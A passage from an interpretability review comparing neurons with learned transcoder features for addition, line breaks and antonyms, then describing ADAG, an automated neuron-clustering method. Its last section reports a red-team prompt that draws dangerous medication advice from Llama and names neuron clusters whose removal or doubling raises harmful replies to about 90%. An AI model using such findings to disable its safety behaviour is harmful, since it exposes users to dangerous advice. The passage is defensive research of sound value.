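The CLT graphs of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku contain several kinds of features that work in parallel. Some, such as the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, track the last digit of the sum. Others track the tens digit or the approximate size of the total.

Arora and colleagues looked for neurons with these roles in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, then used AUC to measure how well each neuron's attribution separated sums ending in a given digit from the rest. An AUC near 0 indicates as good a separation as one near 1. For each of the ten digits, they found at least one neuron with an AUC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 reached 0.999.

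A model has so many neurons that some might separate any set of sums by chance. To test this, the researchers repeated the search using remainders after division by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, AUCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Apart from the last-digit neurons, the search found one neuron that distinguishes odd sums from even ones and one that responds to divisibility by 5, and both properties depend only on the last digit. It is therefore very unlikely that the last-digit neurons separate sums by chance.

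Neurons for the tens digit were noisier. Arora and colleagues suggest that they may track the approximate total instead, as some CLT features do.

Most of these neurons' descriptions give no hint of arithmetic. The description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years such as 2017. The description of another, for sums with a tens digit of 6, is about events around Lyndon B. Johnson, who was US president in the 1960s. A researcher who picked neurons by their descriptions, as in the Dallas study, would probably have missed both.

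Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features on addition in one model. They built on work by Feucht and colleagues (2026), who traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18. These neurons write to a small set of directions, and their responses repeat at regular intervals as the numbers grow. A neuron with a period of 10, for example, would respond the same way to 7, 17 and 27.

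This description is compatible with the CLT account, because the activation of a unit for sums ending in 5 also repeats every ten. The last-digit neurons that Arora and colleagues list are all in layers 19 to 31. The layer-18 neurons may therefore supply information to these later neurons, though confirming that would require tracing the connections between them.

In three open transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the features that write to the same directions as the 28 neurons. Most were neuron features, meaning close copies of single neurons. When the researchers removed these copies' contributions, the model's accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. The other features had no strong effect, and the researchers consider them artefacts of training.

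Part of this agreement is expected, since a good copy of a neuron should have the same effect as the neuron. It is more informative that the features that mattered at this point in the model copied existing neurons, because the transcoders could have learned new units for addition instead. The remaining accuracy of 30.6% is well above guessing, so these features don't account for all of the model's correct answers.

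### Line breaks

In text with a fixed maximum line width, a model needs an estimate of how many characters a line already contains to predict where it ends, but the model receives tokens, not characters. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are each most active at a particular character position. One feature might peak 20 characters into the line and another at 35. Together, these features let the model predict the line break.

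Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, using a Gemma Scope transcoder, and found eight with a clean peak. They plotted each feature's activity against position in the line to get a tuning curve. Seven of the eight curves followed the curve of a single neuron, and in several cases the two nearly coincided.

Most of the seven features also matched their neuron's weights, but one did not. Its curve has the same rounded shape as the neuron's but is sharper, so the feature gives a more precise position. The layer has 20,480 units after the split by sign, so some neuron is fairly likely to have a curve like any given feature's. A match in both curve and weights is therefore much better evidence than a match in the curve alone.

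Tuning curves show what a unit responds to, but not whether Gemma uses it to end lines. The addition experiment is stronger in that respect because it measured what happened to the model's answers.

### Where the units agree and where they differ

In all three cases, researchers found the same kind of information in neurons and in learned features. For addition and line breaks, where Shabalin and Piotrowski could compare both units in the same model, the main reason is that many of the features are copies of neurons. But both comparisons used a layer just past the middle of the model (layer 18 of 32 and layer 20 of 34). Such copies are much rarer in early layers, so the two units might give quite different results there.

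The differences are mostly in precision. The "Dallas" neuron that responds mainly to Houston, the line-position neuron with the broad curve, and the three neurons for "red" are all less specific than one would like.

Arora and colleagues also asked Llama for the opposites of six words in nine languages. They found neurons for the language of the prompt, for concepts such as "hot" and for scales such as temperature, but no single neuron that represented the antonym relation on every prompt. The CLT graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku does include features for that relation. Llama may spread the relation over many neurons, or it may work differently from Claude.

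The MIT licence is the clearest disagreement within one model so far, but both units there were transcoders. The researchers didn't trace one model with both neurons and CLT features in any of the three cases above, so we can't tell from these cases whether CLT graphs leave out steps that neurons would reveal.

### Grouping neurons automatically

A graph with 257 neurons for one short question is too large for most readers, and choosing 23 of them by hand risks the selection problem described above. Graphs of learned features have the same problems. Birardi and Paulo report in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that CLT circuits contain thousands of nodes even for short prompts. Tan, Kabir and colleagues report in *Circuit Oracle* that experts need hours of manual analysis to get a safety-relevant insight from a transcoder graph.

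Arora, Wu and colleagues, who traced the neuron circuits, have since automated the grouping and labelling in *ADAG* (2026), so no one needs to read individual neurons. Their experiments use MLP neurons, but the method would also work with other units.

After tracing the circuit, ADAG computes two lists of numbers for each neuron on each prompt, which together form the neuron's attribution profile. The input attribution lists how much of the neuron's activation comes from each prompt token. The output contribution lists how much the neuron adds to each of the most likely next tokens.

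Earlier labels were based mainly on the text around the token where a unit is active and the words the unit directly promotes. Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that the eight preceding tokens explained the neurons' activations well only in the first three layers. Neurons in deeper layers depend increasingly on text further back, which an attribution profile includes.

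ADAG then compares every pair of neurons. If a is the cosine similarity of their input attributions and b that of their output contributions, with negative values set to zero, the similarity of the pair on one prompt is

2ab / (a + b).

This harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. Two neurons with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 get a score of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If one neuron promotes an answer that the other suppresses, b is negative and the score is 0. ADAG averages the scores over the prompts on which both neurons appear and passes the averages to a standard clustering algorithm. The researchers still choose the number of clusters by hand.

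The scoring rule largely prevents cancellation inside a group. With 64 clusters on the capitals task, almost no pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs under three simpler clustering methods. However, the clusters are not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which measures how much closer units are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one, was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1.

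Finally, language models describe what activates each cluster and what it promotes. ADAG scores these descriptions by simulation, using attributions instead of activations. Arora and colleagues compared the system with an expert by giving both the same information and having them describe eight groups that people had already assembled for the Dallas question. The two did about equally well on inputs, where the language model averaged 0.774 and the expert 0.779. On outputs, the language model averaged 0.812 and the expert 0.648. The language model had an advantage because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts for each group.

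### What ADAG found

For the capitals task, ADAG sorted the neurons into 64 clusters. The researchers then set the clusters to zero one at a time on the Dallas question, which Llama otherwise answers with "Austin" 96.5% of the time. A cluster whose label begins with "not" suppresses the words in the rest of the label.

| Cluster set to zero | Most likely answer | Second most likely |
|---|---|---|
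| "capital city first token" | Texas, 93.4% | Oklahoma, 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin, 52.7% | Oklahoma, 22.1% |
| "capital city initiation" | Austin, 87.9% | Texas, 9.3% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin, 98.4% | Texas, 1.2% |

Of the 25 clusters tested on this question, 22 left "Austin" at 94% or more. The step from state to capital is the best supported, because removing the "capital city first token" cluster also produced "California" instead of "Sacramento" on a second question and raised "Georgia" to 96.5% on a third, where the right answer is Atlanta.

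Llama's most likely answer to that third question is "Georgia" even without any intervention. When the researchers removed a cluster labelled "state name bias", "Atlanta" became the most likely answer, with a probability of 43.6%. ADAG found a likely cause of the error without anyone looking for it.

The evidence for the step from city to state is weaker. Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster made "Austin" much less likely, but it remained the top answer, and removing a similar cluster for Los Angeles and California hardly affected "Sacramento". Suppressing the Texas neurons in the hand-picked circuit did change the top answer, but the multipliers could be as low as −4. The effect was much larger in Qwen3 32B, where removing a cluster for Austin and Dallas reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%.

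Arora and colleagues conclude that ADAG reproduces the earlier findings with no human in the loop. However, the hand-made groups keep Dallas and Texas apart, while the only ADAG cluster label that names Texas combines it with Dallas. A graph with one node for both can't show an edge from Dallas to Texas, which is the first step in the two-step account.

The way ADAG measures similarity may explain this. A Dallas neuron and a Texas neuron that follows it would both trace back to the token "Dallas", and both would promote "Austin". Their profiles would be similar, so the algorithm would tend to put these successive steps into the same cluster. A reader can still inspect the cluster's neurons and their edges, but first has to suspect that it contains more than one step.

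*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* takes a simpler approach, giving the descriptions of neurons or features to a language model and asking it to group them. In automated tests, these groups were as interpretable as those made by people. On a capitals task, the language model produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. But it might assemble a Texas group because it learned in training that Dallas is in Texas, even if the traced model doesn't use that step, and a person might make the same mistake. Steering the group would show whether the traced model depends on it.

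Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four processors and sorted the neurons into 256 clusters. For 18 + 24, these included a cluster for even sums and one for sums near 42, which is also active for sums near 140. This fits earlier work that found a "bag of heuristics" in the model, meaning many partial rules that together give the answer. Removing a single cluster or doubling its activations never changed the top answer. Removing the layer-18 features had a large effect because it took out many related units at once.

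The most practical test used a prompt that makes Llama give dangerous medication advice. The researchers traced variants of the prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 clusters and generated 50 replies for each intervention. Without intervention, 28% of replies were harmful.

| Cluster | Neurons | Harmful replies, cluster removed | Harmful replies, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | 13 | 88% | 20% |
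| "ridiculous-to-introductory" | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| "medication safety deflection" | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| "unsafe pill advice framing" | 38 | 56% | 38% |

Removing the "pills safety redirect" cluster made harmful replies far more common, as its label suggests. It also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%. The "ridiculous-to-introductory" cluster responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt, and doubling it had a similarly large effect.

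The other two clusters in the table don't fit their labels. Removing a cluster that deflects unsafe requests should produce more harmful replies, but removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated them. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" should produce fewer, but the share of harmful replies doubled. ADAG therefore found groups of neurons that strongly affect the model's behaviour, but anyone relying on the labels would have predicted the wrong direction for two of the four effects.
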